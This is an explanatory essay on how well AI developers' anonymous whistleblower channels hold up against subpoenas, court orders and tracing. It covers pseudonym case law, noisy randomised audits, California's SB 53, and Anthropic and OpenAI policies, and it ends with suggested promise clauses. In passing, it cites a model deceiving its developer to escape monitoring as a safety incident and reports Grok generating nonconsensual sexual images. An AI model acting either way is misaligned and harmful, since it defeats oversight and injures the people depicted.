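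The better an anonymous hotline works, the harder this is to prove. If the manufacturer dismisses the engineer a month after the report, it can say it had no idea who sent it. The engineer then needs evidence that managers suspected them, and can seek it with the same discovery tools that threaten whistleblowers. The engineer's lawyers can question managers under oath and ask for messages about the search for the source. Private notes may be discoverable too, and a manager's diary entry about "the troublemaker in testing" could be the engineer's best evidence. In the copyright case, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

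### Suing under a pseudonym

Federal complaints must name the parties, so a plaintiff who wants to sue as "Jane Doe" needs the court's permission. In the Ninth Circuit, the main case is *Does I thru XXIII v. Advanced Textile Corp.* (2000). The plaintiffs, mostly Chinese citizens, worked in garment factories on Saipan and sued over their pay and conditions. The court said judges should allow a pseudonym when the plaintiff's need for anonymity outweighs both the prejudice to the defendant and the public's interest in knowing who is suing. If the plaintiff fears retaliation, the judge considers how severe the threatened harm is, whether the fear is reasonable and how vulnerable the plaintiff is.

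The court let the garment workers use pseudonyms because losing their jobs might have led to deportation and arrest. It described dismissal and blacklisting as fairly typical retaliation, but found the likely consequences for these workers extraordinary. Under this reasoning, an ordinary whistleblower would have difficulty winning permission to use a pseudonym merely by showing that their career would suffer.

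A recent ruling against the AI company xAI was more favourable, but the plaintiffs weren't whistleblowers. Four women alleged that its Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of them without their consent. xAI opposed their use of pseudonyms, saying this would complicate witness interviews and increase its costs. It also asked the judge to make one of the women use her real name, arguing that this would serve the public interest and raise no privacy concerns, according to Mealey's *Entities Behind Grok AI Contest Need For Pseudonymity In Deepfake Suit* (2026).

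On 30 July 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the women could remain anonymous. *Nudified deepfake victims in suit against xAI can remain anonymous* explains that the court found their fears reasonable because other public critics of Grok's deepfakes had suffered harassment campaigns. The women were especially vulnerable because anyone who learned their names could use Grok to make more images. Disclosure could also help strangers find the existing images.

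An AI company's whistleblower could cite the part of the ruling about harassment campaigns, but would have nothing equivalent to the images. The ruling covers only public court filings, so xAI can still learn the women's names in discovery, and the judge may require their real names at trial. According to KQED, xAI has sought to move the case to Texas, which is in a different circuit with its own case law on pseudonyms.

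A pseudonym can't hide a whistleblower from the employer they are suing, because the employer has to know which dismissal it is defending. The pseudonym would mainly protect the engineer from future employers who search court records, which could still matter a great deal to someone who needs another job.

### Hiding what prompted an audit

An audit can expose the person whose report prompted it. Richter and Kusner propose a way to make audits less revealing. They imagine an auditor that oversees many organisations, receives confidential reports about them and repeatedly chooses one to audit. If it always chose the organisation with the most reports, a single report could decide which organisation was audited, and that organisation might realise this.

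In their system, the auditor counts the reports about each organisation since its last audit and adds random noise to each count. It then audits the organisation with the highest noisy count, resets that count to zero and starts again with fresh noise. The organisation can't tell whether a report or the noise caused the audit.

The guarantee is that the existence of a particular report changes the probability of any set of audit histories by at most δ (delta), a number the auditor chooses. If the manufacturer initially thinks there is a probability π that the engineer reported, watching the audits can improve its chance of correctly guessing whether the engineer did so by at most δ times the smaller of π and 1 − π.

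If δ is 0.10 and the manufacturer thinks there is a 50% chance that the engineer reported, seeing the audits can raise its chance of guessing correctly from 50% to at most 55%. If it thinks the chance is 20%, it would be right 80% of the time by guessing that the engineer didn't report, and seeing the audits can raise this to at most 82%. The protection weakens with each further report, and three reports from the same engineer could raise the 55% limit to 65%.

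These figures are averages over all possible outcomes, so an unusual series of audits could still increase the manufacturer's suspicion by more than the average.

The noise also makes audits less accurate. With 50 organisations, 1,000 audit decisions and a δ of 0.10, the paper's formula implies that an organisation must lead every other one by about 32 reports to keep the risk of auditing the wrong one below 5%. That lead includes any noise left over from earlier rounds. An older method, in which the auditor sometimes ignores the reports and picks at random, would choose wrongly at least 88% of the time at the same level of privacy, however large the lead, compared with 98% for purely random choices.

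An auditor that receives thousands of reports might accept this trade-off, but an office that hears from a few AI researchers a year would be auditing almost at random. The system also gives a detailed report of falsified safety tests the same weight as a trivial complaint. Richter and Kusner tested it only in simulations because they couldn't get data from real audits.

### Legal demands that randomised audits don't stop

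The system protects against an employer that watches whom the auditor investigates, but gives little protection against the legal demands described above. It assumes that the auditor keeps the reports secret, so a court order to hand over the reports would defeat it. A government auditor could claim the informer's privilege, but a private evaluator generally couldn't and would have to rely on weaker arguments about confidentiality.

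The auditor's own calculations could also reveal that someone had made a report. An organisation that challenges an audit in court might ask why the auditor chose it. The original counts and the random numbers are existing records, and someone who had both could work out whether the auditor would have chosen the organisation without a report. Once a lawsuit is likely, the auditor may no longer be allowed to delete these records.

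Random selection also doesn't control what the auditor does after choosing a target. A request for one particular pressure test would still suggest that somebody had reported it. Richter and Kusner acknowledge that an overly narrow audit can identify a whistleblower, as can access logs and other information the employer already has. Randomness doesn't change what the engineer must say under oath, either. It could also make a retaliation claim harder to prove, because the manufacturer could argue that the audit gave it no reason to suspect anyone.

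A different design would protect the reporter better against a subpoena. Software could ask all three engineers whether they had seen a falsified test, record each true answer half the time and record a random yes or no the rest of the time. Even if a court ordered the auditor to hand over every recorded answer, a "yes" wouldn't prove what the engineer had said. But it would be strong evidence. If the manufacturer knew that exactly one of the three had answered yes and suspected them equally, a recorded "yes" would by itself raise its suspicion of that engineer from 33% to 60%. The design also wouldn't give an investigator the original spreadsheet, which is what they would most want to see.

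## AI developers' anonymity promises tested against the law

Since January 2026, California's AI safety law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to let some of their staff report dangers anonymously. The law, enacted in September 2025, doesn't limit who can later demand the names of employees who report.

### Who can use California's anonymous process

The duty is in section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025). It applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that has used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train an AI model and has annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions in January 2026. Anthropic has published a framework for complying with SB 53, so it evidently expects to be covered.

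The process is for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The Institute thinks the definition of covered employees could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. It leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who was eligible.

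A narrow definition of who can report also makes whistleblowers easier to identify. If a company lets only 12 people use the form, every report must come from one of them. OpenAI's anonymous line is open to everyone who works for the company, including contractors, so each report could have come from a much larger group.

Covered employees can use the process if they believe in good faith that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules or is endangering the public through a "catastrophic risk". This means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

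The company must update the whistleblower every month on its investigation and what it has done, and each visit to the hotline's mailbox to read an update can create another log entry. At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. This makes it harder for a manager to suppress a warning, but it also puts the report into board papers, where a litigant may find it, and shows it to executives who may recognise the whistleblower's writing.

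Section 1107.1 doesn't mention subpoenas, court orders or confidentiality, so the ordinary rules on discovery and grand juries apply. The Institute also notes that the law doesn't explicitly bar companies from trying to identify anonymous whistleblowers. An employee could argue that a process isn't anonymous if the company traces the people who use it, but no court seems to have ruled on this.

Covered employees can instead report to the state's Attorney General, who runs a whistleblower hotline. The Institute criticises the outside channels for having no confidentiality requirement. SB 53 doesn't add one, but the older section 1102.7 of the Labor Code requires the Attorney General to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during the initial review. California's public bodies also have a version of the informer's privilege, though it too might not cover a report of a danger if no law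 was broken.

### When good faith isn't enough

SB 53 sets a stricter test for protection from retaliation than for use of its anonymous reporting process. An employee needs only good faith to use the process, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the report reveals a danger or violation to have a retaliation claim under section 1107.1. The Institute for Law & AI explains that an employee who meets only the good-faith test has no claim under that section if the company identifies and punishes them.

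Suppose a researcher hears a rumour that a colleague skipped a safety test, and reports it without checking the test records, which would have shown that the colleague ran the test. The researcher was honest, but a judge might decide that a rumour wasn't reasonable cause. Someone who had seen a suspicious document would be in a much better position. The gap therefore matters most to people who have heard something worrying but aren't sure it's true, and they are also the people most likely to want anonymity.

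Employees can qualify for protection more easily if they describe the problem as a breach of the law. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a breach, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. A researcher who reports that the company skipped a test required by its framework therefore doesn't have to show that more than 50 people might die.

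An employee who can show that their report contributed to their punishment has a fairly strong claim, because the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The employee's lawsuit is a bigger deterrent, since a court can award damages and legal fees.

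### New York and the federal bill

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the act closer to SB 53. The act doesn't seem to add a confidentiality rule. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) lists "employee protections for reporting safety concerns", which sounds like a ban on retaliation.

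Congress has not passed a law on AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025, and it went to a committee. It was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch urged Congress to strengthen it in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026).

The bill would protect employees and contractors from retaliation, with reinstatement and double back pay for those who win their cases. It would also stop employers from enforcing nondisclosure agreements against people who had made protected reports. It doesn't appear to require anyone to keep a whistleblower's name secret, and the amendments Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* wouldn't add such a rule. One amendment, like the SEC's Rule 21F-17, would bar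 employers from impeding or discouraging protected reports. That might keep a company from hunting for a source, but it wouldn't stop a judge from ordering disclosure.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about their freedom to warn of AI risks. They wanted companies to set up a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation (quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies*). OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy in October 2024. On 12 January 2026, it replaced that policy with the much longer *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which was still on its website in July.

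Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, published in December 2025, covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that anonymous reports go through NAVEX to the executive responsible for those commitments, or to Anthropic's president if the report concerns that executive. Anthropic's public summary of its commitments, updated in July 2026, still describes an anonymous channel for reporting these breaches.

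The companies' promises concern different things:

| Promise | What it concerns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic "cannot unmask the identity of any reporter" | Technical ability | Demands on NAVEX, demands for the report itself, questions under oath |
| Anthropic has "confidentiality protections in place" | Intention | Any binding legal demand |
| OpenAI has "no way to access the metadata" | Technical ability | Demands on the hotline vendor, demands for the report or for OpenAI's network records |
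| OpenAI shares information on a "strict need-to-know basis" | Intention | Any binding legal demand |
| OpenAI "will respect your request for anonymity" | Intention | Any binding legal demand |
| In the EU, OpenAI won't reveal a name without consent "except where disclosure is required by law" | Legal duty | Court orders and other legal requirements |
| In the EU, OpenAI will give notice first "where legally permitted" | Legal duty | Demands that a court has ordered it to keep secret |

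Anthropic's statement covers only what Anthropic can do, so even if it is true, a whistleblower could still be identified through NAVEX. NAVEX may collect IP addresses for security, and it had received 71 outside requests for customer data by November 2021. If NAVEX now withholds any identifying data from Anthropic, the two companies could agree to share it later. Anthropic guarantees anonymity only within the NAVEX tool, so the guarantee doesn't cover a researcher who emails an executive. Anthropic also doesn't state any exception for legal demands, and an employee could easily read "cannot unmask" as a promise that nobody can identify them.

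OpenAI's statement about metadata (details such as the time and internet address of a report) has the same weakness. It doesn't rule out that the vendor has metadata, and it doesn't cover the records OpenAI's own network may keep of which laptop opened the reporting form and when.

A company may be able to identify an anonymous whistleblower without metadata. AIWI reports that to find the source of a leak, OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and compared these with published news stories. AIWI doesn't say that OpenAI has done this with hotline reports. But the company could use the same method to compare an anonymous report with what its possible authors had written at work, and OpenAI's policy doesn't expressly rule that out.

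OpenAI's most specific promise is in an appendix for EU countries where it has at least 50 employees. The company won't reveal a whistleblower's identity to anyone except authorised staff without explicit consent, unless the law requires disclosure, and it will give notice first if it legally can. This exception is looser than the one in Article 16 of the EU Directive because it doesn't mention necessity or proportionality, or specify whose law must require the disclosure. An American court order might therefore fit OpenAI's wording, but it wouldn't satisfy Article 16.

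A separate appendix warns staff in the United Arab Emirates that OpenAI may have to reveal their identity to the authorities in an official investigation. In South Korea, OpenAI may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports harassment. Employees in San Francisco get no comparable warning about subpoenas and no promise of notice, though discovery is most extensive in the United States. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also criticises OpenAI for promising only EU staff that it will ask for consent before sharing their identities.

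In a 2024 complaint to the SEC, anonymous employees alleged that OpenAI required staff to tell the company about their contacts with regulators. OpenAI's policy improves on that alleged practice, since staff can now go to an outside authority without notifying the company first.

It is less clear what an employee could do if either company broke its promise. AIWI notes that internal policies don't create enforceable rights unless they say so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. OpenAI also hasn't ruled out claiming attorney-client privilege over its investigations, which could hurt an employee who needs internal messages to prove that managers knew who had reported.

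### Other developers

Other large developers have published less. In January 2026, AIWI found that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta hadn't released their internal whistleblowing policies, although Google has a public code of conduct.

A 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives some idea of what those unpublished policies contain. xAI said its policy allows anonymous reports but doesn't specify technical measures to protect identities. Google DeepMind said its policy does specify such measures, and OpenAI and Anthropic said theirs also promise confidentiality to people who give their names. The Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer the whistleblowing questions. The companies were answering multiple-choice questions, and the survey didn't ask how they would respond to a subpoena.

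### One report and four demands

Suppose a developer in San Francisco promises in its safety framework to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A manager in its Munich office marks the test as complete without running it. Five researchers in San Francisco can see the test records, and one of them notices and reports it through a vendor's web form, leaving the name box empty.

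The vendor stores the report and the follow-up messages, and keeps the sender's IP address for 30 days. Its contract lets the developer read the report and messages but not the address log. The researcher used a work laptop, so the developer's own network has a record of which computer opened the form.

| Demand | Holder | Data | Test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil subpoena from investors | Vendor | Report, messages, address log | Relevance and proportionality, weighed against harm to the researcher | The report comes out; the log may too, if it still exists and the researcher's evidence matters |
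| Grand jury subpoena | Vendor and developer | Everything above, plus the developer's network records | Any reasonable possibility of relevance | Almost everything comes out, and prosecutors can identify the researcher |
| EU court order | Developer's German subsidiary | Report and investigation file | Whether the law requires disclosure, and whether it is necessary and proportionate | A redacted report; the name only if the case depends on it |
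| Accused manager's access request | Developer's German subsidiary | Data about the manager | The manager's right to the data against the researcher's right to secrecy | An extract without identifying details |

The investors say the developer misled them about its testing. They can get the report from the developer with an ordinary document request, but they have to subpoena the vendor for the address log. As with the faulty pump, they have a stronger claim to the whistleblower's name if they need to prove what executives knew.

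The address log may show only the office's shared internet address. To find the right laptop, the investors would then need the developer's network records, which they can request from the developer directly. The developer's own files could therefore identify the researcher even if the developer had no access to the vendor's metadata. If neither company has any logs, the investors can question all five researchers under oath.

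The grand jury is investigating whether the developer lied to a federal agency about its tests. The vendor and the developer probably can't resist the grand jury's subpoenas, but a company that receives one can usually warn the whistleblower.

Responding to the subpoena can reveal the researcher to the employer, because someone has to search the network records for the laptop that opened the form. Grand jury secrecy won't prevent this if the searcher works for the developer's security team. The developer could reduce the risk by having an outside law firm do the search and give the results only to prosecutors.

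The EU court order arises when the developer dismisses the manager and the manager challenges the dismissal in a German labour court. The assumption here is that German whistleblowing law covers the report even though the researcher works in California. The researcher's name would add little to the evidence in the developer's server records, unless the manager said that the researcher had deleted the results.

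The manager could also make a data access request instead of suing. A developer that has never tried to trace the researcher may have no source to disclose. But tracing a whistleblower creates new data that others can demand, so if the security team has already matched the report to a laptop, the developer must justify withholding that information.

A manager in California would have weaker rights. California's privacy law lets employees see the data their employer holds about them, but the employer only has to disclose the categories of sources the data came from. The manager could also inspect their personnel file, but the employer may black out the names of employees who aren't supervisors.

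### A promise a developer could keep

A developer can truthfully promise a lot if it distinguishes between what its systems record, what it intends to do, and what a court can make it do. The clauses below assume that the developer uses an outside vendor.

> You can report without giving your name. Our vendor does not record your internet address. An outside auditor checks this every year, and we publish the result.

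This is a claim about technical ability, and the audit gives staff a reason to believe it. It is true only if the vendor has switched off its logs, including those it keeps for security. A court could still order the vendor to start recording addresses, so the developer should promise to warn staff of any such order if the law allows it.

> Our network may record that you opened the form, and what you write may identify you. You can reduce these risks by using a personal device away from work and leaving out details that only you would know.

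Leaving out details makes a report harder to investigate. The investigator can ask for them through the vendor's mailbox, and the whistleblower can then decide whether each answer is worth the risk.

> We will not try to find out who you are, whether by searching network records, comparing writing styles or questioning your colleagues, unless a court orders us to.

SB 53 doesn't expressly require this, but the developer can do it. Some companies would want an exception for threats of violence. An exception for "bad-faith reports" would be much more dangerous, since a manager who dislikes a report can easily convince themselves it was made in bad faith.

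> If you tell us your name, only the two people who handle reports will know it. We will ask for your consent before we tell anyone else, unless the law requires us to disclose it. We will remove identifying details from the copies that our directors see.

SB 53 requires the company to share reports with its directors but doesn't expressly require it to name the people who made them. Directors need to know about a problem such as a skipped test, but rarely who noticed it.

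> Courts, prosecutors and regulators can sometimes make us or our vendor hand over information that identifies you. Our staff must also answer truthfully under oath. We cannot promise to withhold your identity when the law requires us to reveal it.

The developer should give this warning to all its staff, not only those in Europe. It should also tell EU staff that it will disclose a whistleblower's name only where EU or national law requires it and the requirement is necessary and proportionate.

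> If someone demands information that could identify you, we will tell you through the mailbox within two working days, and at least ten days before we hand anything over. If the law forbids this or sets an earlier deadline, we will tell you as soon as we can.

Ten days' notice is usually enough time to find a lawyer and ask for a protective order, but not to get a ruling. The developer's contract with the vendor should require the vendor to give the same notice, because a subpoena may go only to the vendor. An anonymous whistleblower will see the notice only if they keep checking the mailbox, so the developer should tell them to do so even after the investigation ends.

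> We will not give up identifying information voluntarily. We will contest any demand for it when we have a reasonable legal argument. We will first offer a redacted copy, and if a judge orders disclosure, we will ask that only the lawyers see your name.

A developer can promise to object to a demand for a researcher's name, but it can't guarantee that the objection will succeed. It also can't truthfully promise to contest every demand, because lawyers can't make frivolous objections. If a grand jury demands the records, the developer may be able to do little more than ask prosecutors to accept them without the name. Promising to object also has a drawback for the developer, because if investors sue, it might want to name the researcher to show how seriously it took the report.

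> We will pay up to $25,000 for a lawyer of your choice to advise you about the demand. Your lawyer will not have to tell us who you are.

The lawyer could bill the developer under the report's reference number, without naming the client. The figure is only an example, and a long court fight would cost far more.

> We will not use lawsuits or subpoenas to find out which of our current or former staff raised safety concerns, with us or with anyone else.

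Such a clause would have ruled out OpenAI's 2025 demand for the names of former employees who had spoken to the Midas Project, if OpenAI was looking for people who had raised safety concerns. A developer could limit the clause to reports of danger or lawbreaking, so that it could still investigate someone who sells its model weights to a competitor.

> These promises are part of your contract with us, and they continue after you leave.

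A whistleblower might need this clause to have any claim against a developer that broke the other promises. They could use it to seek damages or to ask a judge to prevent a voluntary disclosure. The developer should include the same clause in its agreements with contractors, whom section 1107.1 doesn't protect.
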